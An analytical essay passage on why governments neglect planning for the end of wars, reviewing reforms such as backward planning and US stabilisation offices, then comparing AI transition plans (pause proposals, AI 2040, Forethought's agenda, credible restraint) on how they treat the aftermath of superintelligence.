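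Suppose that governments have fought 200 wars and neglected the ending in 80 of them, or 40 percent. Suppose also that 48 of those 80 wars (60 percent) ended badly, as did 24 of the other 120 (20 percent). A historian who studied only the 72 wars that ended badly would find neglect in 48 of them and conclude that governments neglect the ending two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

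Hindsight adds to this error. After a failure, investigators search the files, and in any large government they will find somebody who predicted the trouble. Nobody spends years looking for ignored warnings in a war that turned out well, although there may be just as many. RAND's study of Iraq exists because the occupation went badly. If an official in 1945 had written a memo predicting that the Japanese would fight the occupation for a decade, few people would know about it.

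Wars that never happened are also missing from the evidence. Suppose 100 governments consider going to war, and 50 of them carefully study what would follow. If 40 of those 50 decide against war because of what they find, but only 10 of the other 50 drop the idea, 50 wars will take place, 40 of them without such a study. Someone looking only at wars would see neglect in 80 percent of cases, even though half of the governments had done the study. This pattern would support Iklé's view that the best use of thinking about endings is to avoid starting wars.

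Rose is less open to the charge of picking failures than he may seem, because he covers nearly all the large American wars of his period, including the Second World War, which the United States won. His sample is still narrow, since all the wars are American and most were fought far from home, where the government could bear the consequences of leaving. He also leaves out small operations such as the 1989 invasion of Panama, although that one would have supported his case, because the plan for restoring order was unfinished when the troops went in.

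Iklé looks beyond the United States, but access to archives probably influences which wars anyone can study. American and British records eventually open, and Germany and Japan lost control of theirs when they were defeated. Historians know far less about planning in Beijing or Hanoi.

India's 1971 war with Pakistan is a good example of the planning for a war's end that both books leave out. Bengali leaders from East Pakistan formed a government in exile that April, and India sheltered it. When India went to war in December and won in thirteen days, that government was ready to take over the new state of Bangladesh. Indian troops had left by the middle of March 1972. India had an easier job than the Americans in Iraq, because most of the population welcomed its army and the Bengali leaders it backed had won an election the year before. India also left Kashmir unsettled. But its leaders had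 worked out months ahead who would govern after the war, which the Bush administration was still debating for Iraq in March 2003.

One Indian success does not show that most governments plan well, any more than Iraq shows that most plan badly.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test would take a random sample from a list of wars compiled without regard to how they ended. The Correlates of War dataset lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. To include governments that decided against war, a researcher could add cases from the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers nearly 500 crises since 1918, many of which never became wars.

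Then the researcher would have to measure the planning for both the opening and the ending of each war. For the ending, he could record whether the government had written down the settlement it wanted, which office was responsible, how many staff and how much money it had, and whether anyone in a position to object had tested the assumptions. He would then ask the same questions about the first campaign. Only documents written before the war began should count, because memoirs tend to exaggerate people's foresight.

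The readers who score the documents should also not know how the war turned out. This is hard to arrange, because any historian who reads a Japanese planning paper from 1941 knows what happened next. Editors could remove names and dates, or ask readers to score one page at a time. Two readers should score each file separately so that the researcher can see how often they disagree.

Finding out whether planning helps would be even harder. Governments may plan most when they expect a difficult aftermath, so planned endings could look worse than unplanned ones even if the plans did some good. A researcher would have to compare wars with similar aims, enemies and troop numbers, and with only 95 wars on the list would soon run out of good matches.

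Existing datasets contain parts of what he would need. Correlates of War records dates, deaths and who won. Patricia Sullivan's data on military interventions by major powers since 1945 come closest, because they record the political aim of each intervention and whether the government achieved it. Page Fortna, another political scientist, collected the terms of ceasefires between states after 1946 and how long each one lasted. None of these datasets records who planned for the aftermath or with what resources. That information is mostly in archives that nobody has searched for this purpose.

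Researchers could do a smaller study now by taking twenty or thirty wars from countries whose older files are open, including several that ended well, and scoring the plans as described. The wars that ended well would matter most. If their planners had neglected the ending about as often as the planners of wars that ended badly, Iklé and Rose would be right that neglect is common but would probably be overstating the damage it does.

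## What has been tried to make planners attend to the ending?

Nobody has measured how often governments neglect the end of a war, but reformers have spent decades trying to make them consider it. They have proposed planning methods, tests for presidents to apply before going to war, and offices devoted to the aftermath. The United States has tried several of these proposals, but since 2025 it has been closing or merging the offices.

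### Planning backwards

Rose proposes that planners "reverse the direction of the sequence", starting with Phase IV and treating the earlier phases only as preparation for it. He calls this an "easy fix", and RAND's study of Iraq suggests much the same thing in passing. Tierney developed the idea into a procedure he calls reverse engineering victory.

The planners first describe the end state in as much detail as they can: who controls which territory, what the political system and the economy look like, and when all this should be in place. Then they work backward from it one step at a time. They also ask what has to be true a month, six months and a year before the target date, and which troops and other resources they would need at each point.

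Tierney's example is an Iraq that is a stable and reasonably democratic ally by 2006. That would require national elections in 2005, with security forces already in place to protect them. Before that, Iraqis and Americans would have to agree on an authority to command and pay those forces. The table continues this chain back to the invasion and compares it with what happened.

| Date | What the plan needs | What happened |
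|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A government that most Iraqis accept | Sunni and Shia militias fought a civil war |
| 2005 | National elections | Iraq voted in January and December, but most Sunni Arabs boycotted the first vote |
| 2004 | Iraqi forces that can guard the polls | The Americans were still building a new army, having dissolved the old one |
| Summer 2003 | An Iraqi authority to command and pay them | Bremer had dropped the planned authority and ruled by decree |
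| Before March 2003 | Agreement on that authority, and enough troops to keep order meanwhile | Washington agreed on the authority in early March and sent too few troops |

A planner who worked through this chain in 2002 would have had reason to change several early decisions. The quickest source of Iraqi forces was the existing army, so dissolving it would delay the whole schedule. The argument over who would govern could not wait until two weeks before the invasion. Foreign troops would have to keep order until the Iraqis were ready, which was a reason to let the 1st Cavalry Division continue deploying. A list of voters depends on records, so somebody would have to guard the ministry that kept them. Tierney adds that an alliance with a minor local leader might seem unimportant when the regime falls but prove useful later, when politics opens up.

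Planners can also use the chain as a rough check on their confidence. Suppose each of the five conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. The chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An official who thinks each step is likely may not notice that the chain as a whole will probably fail. If planners can't find a plausible path, Tierney thinks they may need to reconsider the war.

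The procedure is meant to correct vague optimism about the last phase and the habit of treating stabilisation as a separate, later job. Tierney expects it to work partly by making the future less abstract, an argument he takes from construal level theory, which has since replicated poorly. It might still help because people find gaps in a plan when they have to write down dates and numbers. But Tierney supports it with analogies and names no government that has planned a war this way, so there is no evidence yet that it changes plans or outcomes.

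### The enemy's move

Tierney draws an analogy with chess. José Raúl Capablanca, the Cuban world champion of the 1920s, told players to study endings before anything else, because the opening and middle game make sense only in relation to them. He would secure a small advantage early, such as three pawns against two on one side of the board, knowing it could win the game much later.

Chess endings are easier to study than the ends of wars because they have fewer pieces than the opening and follow the same rules. A war often involves more parties at its end than at its start. In Iraq, the Americans began by fighting one government and ended up dealing with militias, exiles, clerics and neighbouring states.

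Tierney also compares his method to backward induction, the game theory technique of solving a game from its last move. But backward induction includes the other side's moves, while a list of one's own milestones can easily leave them out. In the invented war, suppose Velden's port is worth 100 to Karsk intact and 20 wrecked, and Karsk would lose 30 taking it. Karsk's planners plan backward from an intact port, conclude that their guns must spare the cranes, and expect a net gain of 70. But Velden's commander has no reason to leave the cranes standing for an enemy, so he blows them up as he surrenders, and Karsk ends up with a net loss of 10.

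Planners who considered his last move would have foreseen this. They might have offered Velden a quarter of the port's income if it handed over the docks undamaged. If Velden believed the offer, Karsk would get 75 less 30, or 45. The important early choice is to make the offer before the encirclement, and a list of Karsk's own steps would probably have left that out.

The Iraqi elections illustrate the same problem. They took place roughly when Tierney's example requires, but Sunni leaders could still tell their followers to stay home and insurgents could go on fighting. Tierney accepts that the enemy's response and changing aims will upset any such path, and he wants the exercise to inform the war plan, not replace it. He also concedes that overconfident officials could do it badly. Rumsfeld's officials, for example, could have worked backward from a friendly Iraq in September 2003 and concluded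 that very few steps were needed to get there.

### People whose job is to object

Tierney also suggests appointing a devil's advocate, a senior official who has to criticise the proposed strategy, to counter overconfidence and expose untested assumptions. He acknowledges that colleagues may discount objections from someone who has to object, and may feel surer of the plan for having heard them. So he also mentions a "murder board", a committee of prominent people who try to kill the plan and are harder to ignore than a single critic.

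The planning for Iraq provides some evidence on this remedy. Steven Peterson's red team persuaded General McKiernan to order a separate plan for Phase IV, but McKiernan left the combat plan unchanged and the new plan came with no extra troops.

Teaching officers about failure is a slower version of the same remedy. A 1971 review of army education found that in war games "the U.S. Army always wins with relative ease". It recommended that every curriculum include frank studies of unsuccessful American campaigns. The advice does not seem to have had much effect, since the military was still restoring sunken fleets in war games in 2002.

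### The Weinberger and Powell tests

In a speech in November 1984, a year after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, proposed six tests for using force. He said the United States should fight only for vital interests, with the clear intention of winning, and with defined political and military objectives. It should also keep adjusting its forces to those objectives, have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress, and use force only as a last resort.

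These tests address the failure to examine whether the military plan can achieve the political aim. Iklé's three lessons of 1991 partly overlap with them. But a president could pass all six tests without knowing who would govern the defeated country. The test of public support may make the neglect worse, since it gives officials another reason to understate the cost of the aftermath.

Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant, came closer to addressing how wars end in a 1992 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He asked whether the objective was important and clearly defined, whether other means had failed, and what force would cost. He also asked how the situation might develop after force had changed it. Journalists later turned such questions into a "Powell doctrine" and added the demand for an exit strategy, although Powell warned against fixed rules.

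The Gulf War of 1991, which had a limited aim and ample force, is the best evidence that the tests influenced a war. Krepon thinks the elder Bush's government embraced Iklé's lessons and the younger Bush's forgot them. But the limited aim in 1991 left open what would happen to Saddam. In August 2002 Powell, by then secretary of state, warned the younger Bush that an invasion would make him responsible for 25 million Iraqis, according to the journalist Bob Woodward. Powell was the person most associated with asking how a war would end, yet planning for the aftermath hardly improved after his warning.

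### Termination criteria

American joint doctrine, which guides all the armed services, has a more formal version of these tests, called termination criteria. These are the standards, approved by the president or the secretary of defense, that must be met before a military operation can end. They are supposed to stop commanders from treating the enemy's defeat as the end of the job.

In *Winning the Peace*, a report for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Carafano, Dillon and Roberts (2005) wanted planners to settle the end state in the earliest operational planning. If the United States was going to leave a country without putting it on a path to stability, they thought this should be a conscious decision. They also took three conditions from the planners of the Second World War: the occupier has to prevent mass death from hunger and disease, establish a government that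 people regard as legitimate, and give it adequate security forces.

The list is modest enough to use, but someone still has to judge whether a country meets it. In June 2005, less than a year before Iraq's civil war, Carafano and colleagues saw signs that the country was beginning to meet it and expected Iraqi leaders to take over the rebuilding soon.

Termination criteria also do little without the resources to meet them. Tommy Franks advised leaving Iraq only when Iraqis could govern themselves, which was in effect a termination criterion, but neither he nor Bush made sure that the invasion force could bring this about. There is no clear evidence that stating a termination criterion has changed how a war ended.

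### The Pentagon's 2005 directive

The most direct attempt to change the military's preference for battle was Directive 3000.05, which Rumsfeld's Defense Department issued in November 2005. It made stability operations a core mission with priority comparable to combat, and required the services to provide for them in doctrine, training, equipment and planning. A later version, quoted in the anniversary journal of PKSOI, the army's peacekeeping institute, required "proficiency equivalent to combat operations".

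American methods in Iraq changed soon afterwards. Bush replaced Rumsfeld, sent about 28,000 more soldiers and adopted a counterinsurgency strategy. Violence fell, though Chayes and Nolan note that supporters and critics of this "surge" disagree about why. Because these changes came at almost the same time, it is hard to give the directive much of the credit.

Libya was a better test, because the United States helped overthrow its government in 2011, six years after the directive. Barack Obama said in 2016 that failing to plan for the day after was probably his worst mistake as president. He had ruled out sending ground troops, so even a military trained for stabilisation would have had little to do there.

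By then the Pentagon had backed away from parity. It announced in 2012 that it would no longer size its forces for large, prolonged stability operations. In 2018 it reissued the directive, giving the military a supporting role behind the State Department. In the memo that opens the January 2026 defence strategy, Pete Hegseth attacks earlier governments for "grandiose nation-building projects", according to STARRS's *The Department of War has released its 2026 National Defense Strategy*.

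### The State Department's stabilisation bureau

Bush created a Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization at the State Department in 2004, and Congress wrote the job into law in 2008. Under Obama, the office became the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations (CSO). The office was meant to fix the problem of handovers by making a permanent civilian body responsible for the aftermath of war, after Jay Garner had to assemble an office in four or five weeks.

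John Mongan, who worked there for twenty years, describes in *The End of CSO* how the department's security staff once planned a new mission in an African country. They calculated that it would need 50 security and military personnel, which left room for four people to do the diplomacy. Nobody then asked what those four could achieve that would justify the risk to the other 50, which is the kind of question CSO's planners were supposed to ask.

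From 2020 the bureau wrote plans for ten countries under the Global Fragility Act, a law meant to prevent conflict in unstable states. The plans had defined goals and indicators of progress, but nobody connected them to the planning for embassy staff and security. Mongan, who otherwise defends the bureau, calls this "a gaping flaw". He gives no case in which one of the bureau's plans changed how a war ended.

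On 29 May 2025 the State Department sent Congress a plan to abolish the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations (CSO), according to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan* (2025). The department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) justifies the wider reorganisation by arguing that too many offices had overlapping mandates and slowed the response to crises. The refugee bureau took over the coordinator's legal duties and disaster relief, and a foreign assistance office took over responsibility for the Global Fragility Act. The layoffs that followed fell mainly on offices marked for closure, including CSO, as Devex's *The RIF ax officially comes down at the US State Department* reported.

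Within a year the United States had removed Venezuela's president and gone to war with Iran. Friedman argues in *Can the United States Enable Post-Conflict Stability?* that both operations exposed a lack of the ties with local civic groups that the American aid agency and the closed offices used to maintain. Will Todman, a contributor to the same collection, points out that only three of the nine countries Iran struck on the first day had an American ambassador. According to a former employee's count in PBS's *How State Department cuts of Middle East experts affect U.S.'s handling*, the State Department had also cut more than 80 people from its Middle East bureau.

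CSO might not have produced a plan for Iran, and Trump might not have used one. Its predecessor existed when Obama intervened in Libya. The stronger argument for keeping such a bureau is that a president who changes his mind after the bombing starts can use trained people at once, whereas training new ones takes years.

### The army's peacekeeping institute

The army founded its Peacekeeping Institute at the Army War College in 1993 to preserve what soldiers were learning in Somalia and the Balkans. Carafano and colleagues blame the army's poor record on a "tradition of forgetting", which the institute was meant to remedy. Yet the army nearly closed it in 2002 and 2003, while other officers were planning the invasion of Iraq. A contributor to the institute's anniversary journal recalls that a small group worked to save it.

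In October 2003, with the insurgency growing, the army kept the institute and added "stability operations" to its name, according to *Army Institute Provides ABCs for Peacekeeping Operations* (2003). By 2018 the army was again about to eliminate it, and national security specialists protested in an open letter, *Save the U.S. Army’s Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute* (War on the Rocks, 2018). The institute survived again. It has written doctrine and trained officers, but there is no public evidence that its work changed a particular war plan.

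In early 2025 the army renamed its Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute the Security Force Assistance and Stability Integration Directorate. Bortz (2025), in the army news story *New Name, Expanded Mission for Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute*, explains that the institute had also taken on doctrine and training for units that advise foreign armies. Peacekeeping remained one of its main missions.

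The army then began closing the adviser units. It shut their headquarters in January 2026 in a restructuring meant to prioritize combat, according to Military Times' *Army inactivates Security Force Assistance Command* (2026). By October one adviser brigade was left. It concentrates on training allies in the Pacific, according to Nieberg's *Why the Army only has one Security Force Assistance Brigade left* (2026).

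## Do plans for the transition to advanced AI stop at the decisive moment?

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill made a complaint about artificial intelligence (AI) that closely resembles Iklé's complaint about war. Many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Yet MacAskill wrote in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research institute where he works, that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence". He thought few people were even asking what would happen if the companies succeeded.

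Like Iklé, Rose and Strachan, MacAskill made the complaint while introducing his own work on the subject, and he didn't back it with a count. Read literally, his claim is too strong. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites three books published since 2024 that discuss good futures with advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wrote a long essay in 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace.

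But a writer can describe a good future and be as vague about how to reach it as Karsk's ministers were when they talked about an outlet to the sea. AI transition plans are a more useful comparison with war. They are published accounts of how a company, government or research group expects the world to get safely through the arrival of advanced AI. The decisive moment in such a plan is usually the building of a safe superintelligence or an agreement not to build one. A plan neglects the aftermath if it describes that moment carefully but leaves open who governs afterwards and with what resources.

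### Theories of victory

Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of Convergence Analysis, a research group, have proposed a standard for such plans. They borrow the military phrase "theory of victory", which means a desired outcome and an explanation of how one's actions will bring it about. They call the outcome an "endgame", though it is closer to what soldiers call an end state.

The outcome Katzke and Bullock want is existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible and stays so. That outcome should also keep humanity's options open, so that people are not stuck with a bad or mediocre future merely because it is safe. The strategy has to be plausible and specific enough to act on, so it can't rely on luck. It should also work under different assumptions, for example about how soon advanced AI arrives. Katzke and Bullock therefore expect a good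 theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans.

They suggest that the expected time before a catastrophe should be several hundred or several thousand years. This is less demanding than it sounds. If the yearly risk is constant at *r*, the average wait is 1/*r* years, so an average wait of 1,000 years means a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. With an average wait of 300 years, it is about 28 percent, which few people would call negligible.

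Katzke and Bullock consider three candidates without choosing among them. The first is an international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold. The second, which they call an "AI Leviathan", is a single, well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to keep everyone safe. The third is defensive acceleration, in which governments and companies develop protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones.

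The early nuclear age shows how easily a theory of victory can overlook the aftermath. In 1945 Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly of the atomic bomb to impose disarmament on other countries. If this took one or two wars, he wrote, "they would be brief, and would soon end in decisive American victory". Albert Einstein considered the same policy and rejected the war largely because of what would follow it. He expected Western Europe to be in worse ruins than Germany then was, and Americans to spend generations rebuilding it and policing the Soviet Union.

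Katzke and Bullock say that they do not describe how people would flourish once they were safe. This limit is reasonable, but it means a plan could fully meet their standard and still not satisfy MacAskill.

### What the companies propose

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, announced within days of each other that they wanted the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic did so in *When AI Builds Itself* and OpenAI in *Built to Benefit Everyone*, a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

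The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that a pause would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither company promised to stop first. The institute adds that the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide. A pause with no rule for lifting it is like a ceasefire signed without discussing a settlement.

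Genewein and colleagues deliberately look further ahead, asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level, might develop into a system more capable than large organisations of people. Their work is mainly technical. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment in computing grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing go three times as far. Together, these multiply the effective supply of computing by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, the supply would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

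They also ask where human society will "end up when we come out the other side", but they don't set out to answer that question. This mix of careful figures and an open question resembles Germany's submarine plan of 1917, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because a technical report has good reason to keep to its subject, while the German planners were about to act on their plan.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be one decisive moment. They think advanced AI may bring a series of transformative changes. If so, the aftermath of one change will begin before the next arrives, and anyone who puts off the political questions until the transition is over may never get to them.

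### What the strategists propose

Several strategists expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate every other country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of the best-known works on this possibility.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States has to win the race to superintelligence and should offer China a deal once its victory is clear. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. This is at least the outline of a settlement, and it comes when Rose would want it to, when the outcome is clear and the winner still has leverage.

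The other is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to prevent such a victory. They propose that states threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres, to deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. For them, success is a balance that rivals have to maintain.

Amadori and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a state that won the race could keep its own society stable. Aschenbrenner's deal is about relations with China, so it would not settle that question.

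The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helps run the Future of Life Institute, wants nobody to build superhuman general-purpose AI. He argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, in a passage Katzke and Bullock quote, that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it wants from weaker and more transparent systems. If some benefits require superhuman systems, he says, people can build them later, once they judge them safe. He concedes that even the weaker systems will be very disruptive.

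### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later.

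Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly, writing that the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

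The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits for the most advanced models, according to Webindia123. These are ways of supervising the companies while they build advanced AI, and none of the reported terms concerns the world after it is built.

### The plans side by side

The table compares seven plans on the same five questions. One is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. The answers are one reader's interpretation, and another reader might well disagree with some of them. The row for OpenAI and Anthropic covers only their pause proposals.

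| Plan | What counts as success | The period after it | Who governs then | Resources and dates | On partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pause proposals, 2026 | The leading developers stop together | No rule for lifting the pause | No named judge; OpenAI wants global institutions | No defined trigger | Neither company promises to stop alone |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | None; the report maps possible paths | A series of large changes | Outside its main subject | Computing grows about tenfold a year | Bottlenecks may slow or stop progress |
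| *AI 2040*, 2026 | A safe superintelligence and a flourishing world | An epilogue, a citizens' dividend and a plan for space | Many countries and companies under a US-China deal | Deal in 2029, superintelligence in 2040 | A supplement on the deal's decline; four alternative plans |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | No state gains a monopoly | Deterrence continues | Existing states | Sabotage, control of chips | Rivals escalate the sabotage |
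| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | The United States wins the race | A deal with China | The United States and its allies set the terms | AGI plausible by 2027 | China becomes a formidable rival |
| Aguirre's halt | Nobody builds superhuman general-purpose AI | People use weaker systems and may reconsider | Governments acting together | Tight control of computing | Strong incentives to defect |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies adopt controls and audits | Not among the reported terms | Companies police themselves; laws may follow | Four layers of controls and audits | The pledge is voluntary |

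MacAskill's complaint fits some of these plans much better than others. The pause proposals and the accord stop at the decisive moment or before it. Aschenbrenner describes a settlement, but only in a few sentences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a balance with no obvious end, so they need to explain how states would maintain it more than what would follow it. Only *AI 2040* combines dates, a description of the aftermath and some account of what to do if the plan fails.

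These seven plans are prominent and were chosen to differ from one another, so the table can't show what share of all plans neglect the aftermath. It is also somewhat harsh on plans for a halt. Someone who wants to stop a dangerous project doesn't first need a theory of the good society, just as Velden's government could ask for a ceasefire before it knew who would own the docks. But a halt that lasts for decades becomes a way of governing the world, and somebody has to decide who inspects the data centres and who may end the halt.

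The companies and the government also seem to be leaving the aftermath to each other, as Tommy Franks and the civilians in Washington did with Iraq in 2003. In his 2024 essay *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described what the company had to get right. He divided the work into preparation, a period in which AI systems do much of the safety research, and life afterwards. The last part was the shortest, and he expected governments to be so involved by then that the company would have few major decisions to make. Two years later the American government signed an accord that relies mainly on the companies' own controls, while OpenAI called for global institutions.

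### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors describe what they think should happen instead, recommending policies and predicting their effects.

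In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. The countries deliberately make it possible for each to destroy the others' computing, to keep everyone to the deal. They build superintelligence only in 2040. Without the deal, according to the scenario, it would have arrived in 2030.

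This is a slowdown only compared with the same team's other forecasts. By the middle of the 2030s, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo. World output grows about 200-fold during the decade, or roughly 70 percent a year. A payment called the Citizen's Dividend spreads the gains, so the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold. The plan also includes auctions of permits to automate work, as Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. It therefore covers how people would live without wages, which corresponds to the question of who would pay the dockers.

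They reached this level of detail through what they call scenario scrutiny, which means writing a plausible step-by-step story in which a policy succeeds and seeing where the story breaks down. They say most proposals fail this test, and they suspect that people avoid it because it exposes problems in their own favourite policies. The method closely resembles Tierney's reverse engineering, but it includes rivals' moves, which his Iraq example does not. They also held tabletop exercises. Scott Alexander made a similar point in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), where he suggested asking of any AI proposal where it all ends up. He thought it was a problem if people's minds go blank at the question.

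The last stage of the plan is still the least certain. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one author explained that the epilogue describes particular solutions because the team wanted to be more concrete than "handoff to the AIs", but that in practice people should mostly be handing the problems over to AI by then. He agreed that it may be very hard to make AI systems good enough at philosophy for this, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. So the final stage of the most detailed plan for the aftermath relies on an ability that the team does not know how to produce.

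In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, a reader objected to an earlier step in the plan. The reader said the plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, and that it leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The reader thought a takeover had strong political appeal, and doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The objection is serious because a plan that depends on dozens of independent companies would need rewriting if Washington owned the American ones.

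### Forethought's preparedness agenda

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) contains one of the fullest lists of what the aftermath would involve. MacAskill co-wrote it ten months before he complained that almost nobody had a vision of that aftermath. The paper argues against the "all or nothing" view that humanity either fails at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and loses control forever, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve everything else. This view is perhaps the clearest case in AI of treating the decisive moment as the whole problem.

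Their argument starts with the speed of AI progress. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI research effort rivals human effort, they expect a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day.

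Technology would speed up far more than people and institutions. Legislatures would still meet on their usual schedule, and officials would still need to sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments could not learn by trial and error as they normally do, and would have to prepare for some decisions in advance.

The paper lists ten kinds of challenge, including a takeover by AI and a takeover by the people who control it. Governments may also face new weapons, a scramble for resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. AI could make it easier or harder for the public to find out what is true. The last item is "unknown unknowns", an admission that the list is probably incomplete.

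The practical part of the agenda consists of steps people can take now. Democratic countries could spread data centres and chip production among themselves so that no single group controls the technology. Voters and boards could try to ensure that the politicians and executives in charge are competent and accountable. Developers could build AI tools that help officials make decisions, and governments could remove rules that would stop their staff from using them. Lawyers could begin work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. More people could also study the subject, so that officials would have less to catch up on when they had to decide.

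Most of this is prepared capacity, because the tools and the trained people would be useful in many futures. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* goes further on power between states. It recommends trying to stop any single country, even a democracy, from dominating the world after AGI, because a government that no longer needs its people's labour could easily become autocratic. It suggests developing AGI through a multinational project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making chips. It concedes that such steps have risks, including a faster arms race.

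The agenda shows that some people have thought about the aftermath, but it has the same weakness as the State Department's Future of Iraq project. It identifies the problems and some useful work, but most of the tasks have no one assigned to them, no funding and no dates. This is hardly Forethought's fault, since it is a small research institute and can't assign tasks to governments.

### Could the winner promise restraint?

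Aschenbrenner's deal depends on China believing an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise credible. If China or Russia expected the United States to use AI to threaten its survival, which the paper calls "trampling", it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties with any American promise. Powerful AI would change what the United States could gain by breaking it, which they call the power shift problem. Promising in public usually helps because it puts a leader's reputation at risk, and other states can punish a liar later. But states that have been overpowered cannot punish anyone, and American voters may not object to a broken promise that benefited them. If an aggressive government stood to gain 1,000 from breaking the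 promise and lose 50 in reputation, it would make the promise, wait, and break it.

The other difficulty is the type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions can change. A president who sincerely intends restraint will leave office, and power on this scale may alter the intentions of whoever holds it. China could therefore believe everything the current president said and still fear what the United States might do later.

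The paper therefore considers measures that go beyond words. The government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for an AI model's behavior, or use hardware that prevents systems from having certain abilities. It could limit who in the government may use the most powerful systems and for what. The most reliable measures would be "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible, but several of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

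Patell and Guest think credible restraint is difficult in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the Americans will get such power and keep it to themselves. It becomes easier when rivals are unsure. Suppose Karsk is developing a weapon that might let it destroy Velden, and Velden is considering attacking first. Velden counts being destroyed as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 15, so it attacks if it puts the chance of destruction above 15 percent. If Velden is certain that Karsk will succeed, Karsk has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 15 percent. But if Velden thinks there is an even chance that the weapon is possible and, if so, an even chance that Karsk can build it, the chance of Karsk having it is 25 percent. Velden then holds back if it puts the chance of misuse below 60 percent.

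Patell and Guest say the purpose of restraint is to spare the United States a war, though some critics may see it as making concessions to enemies. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win. They argue only that governments should weigh restraint against the alternatives, not that it is the best policy.

*Demonstrating Restraint* is probably the closest thing in this literature to what Rose wanted from planners, because it asks what a possible winner would have to arrange before winning. But its scope is narrow. A credible promise not to destroy China would not settle who writes the rules for AI, who gets the wealth, or what happens to countries that never took part in the race.

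### Jobs and wealth

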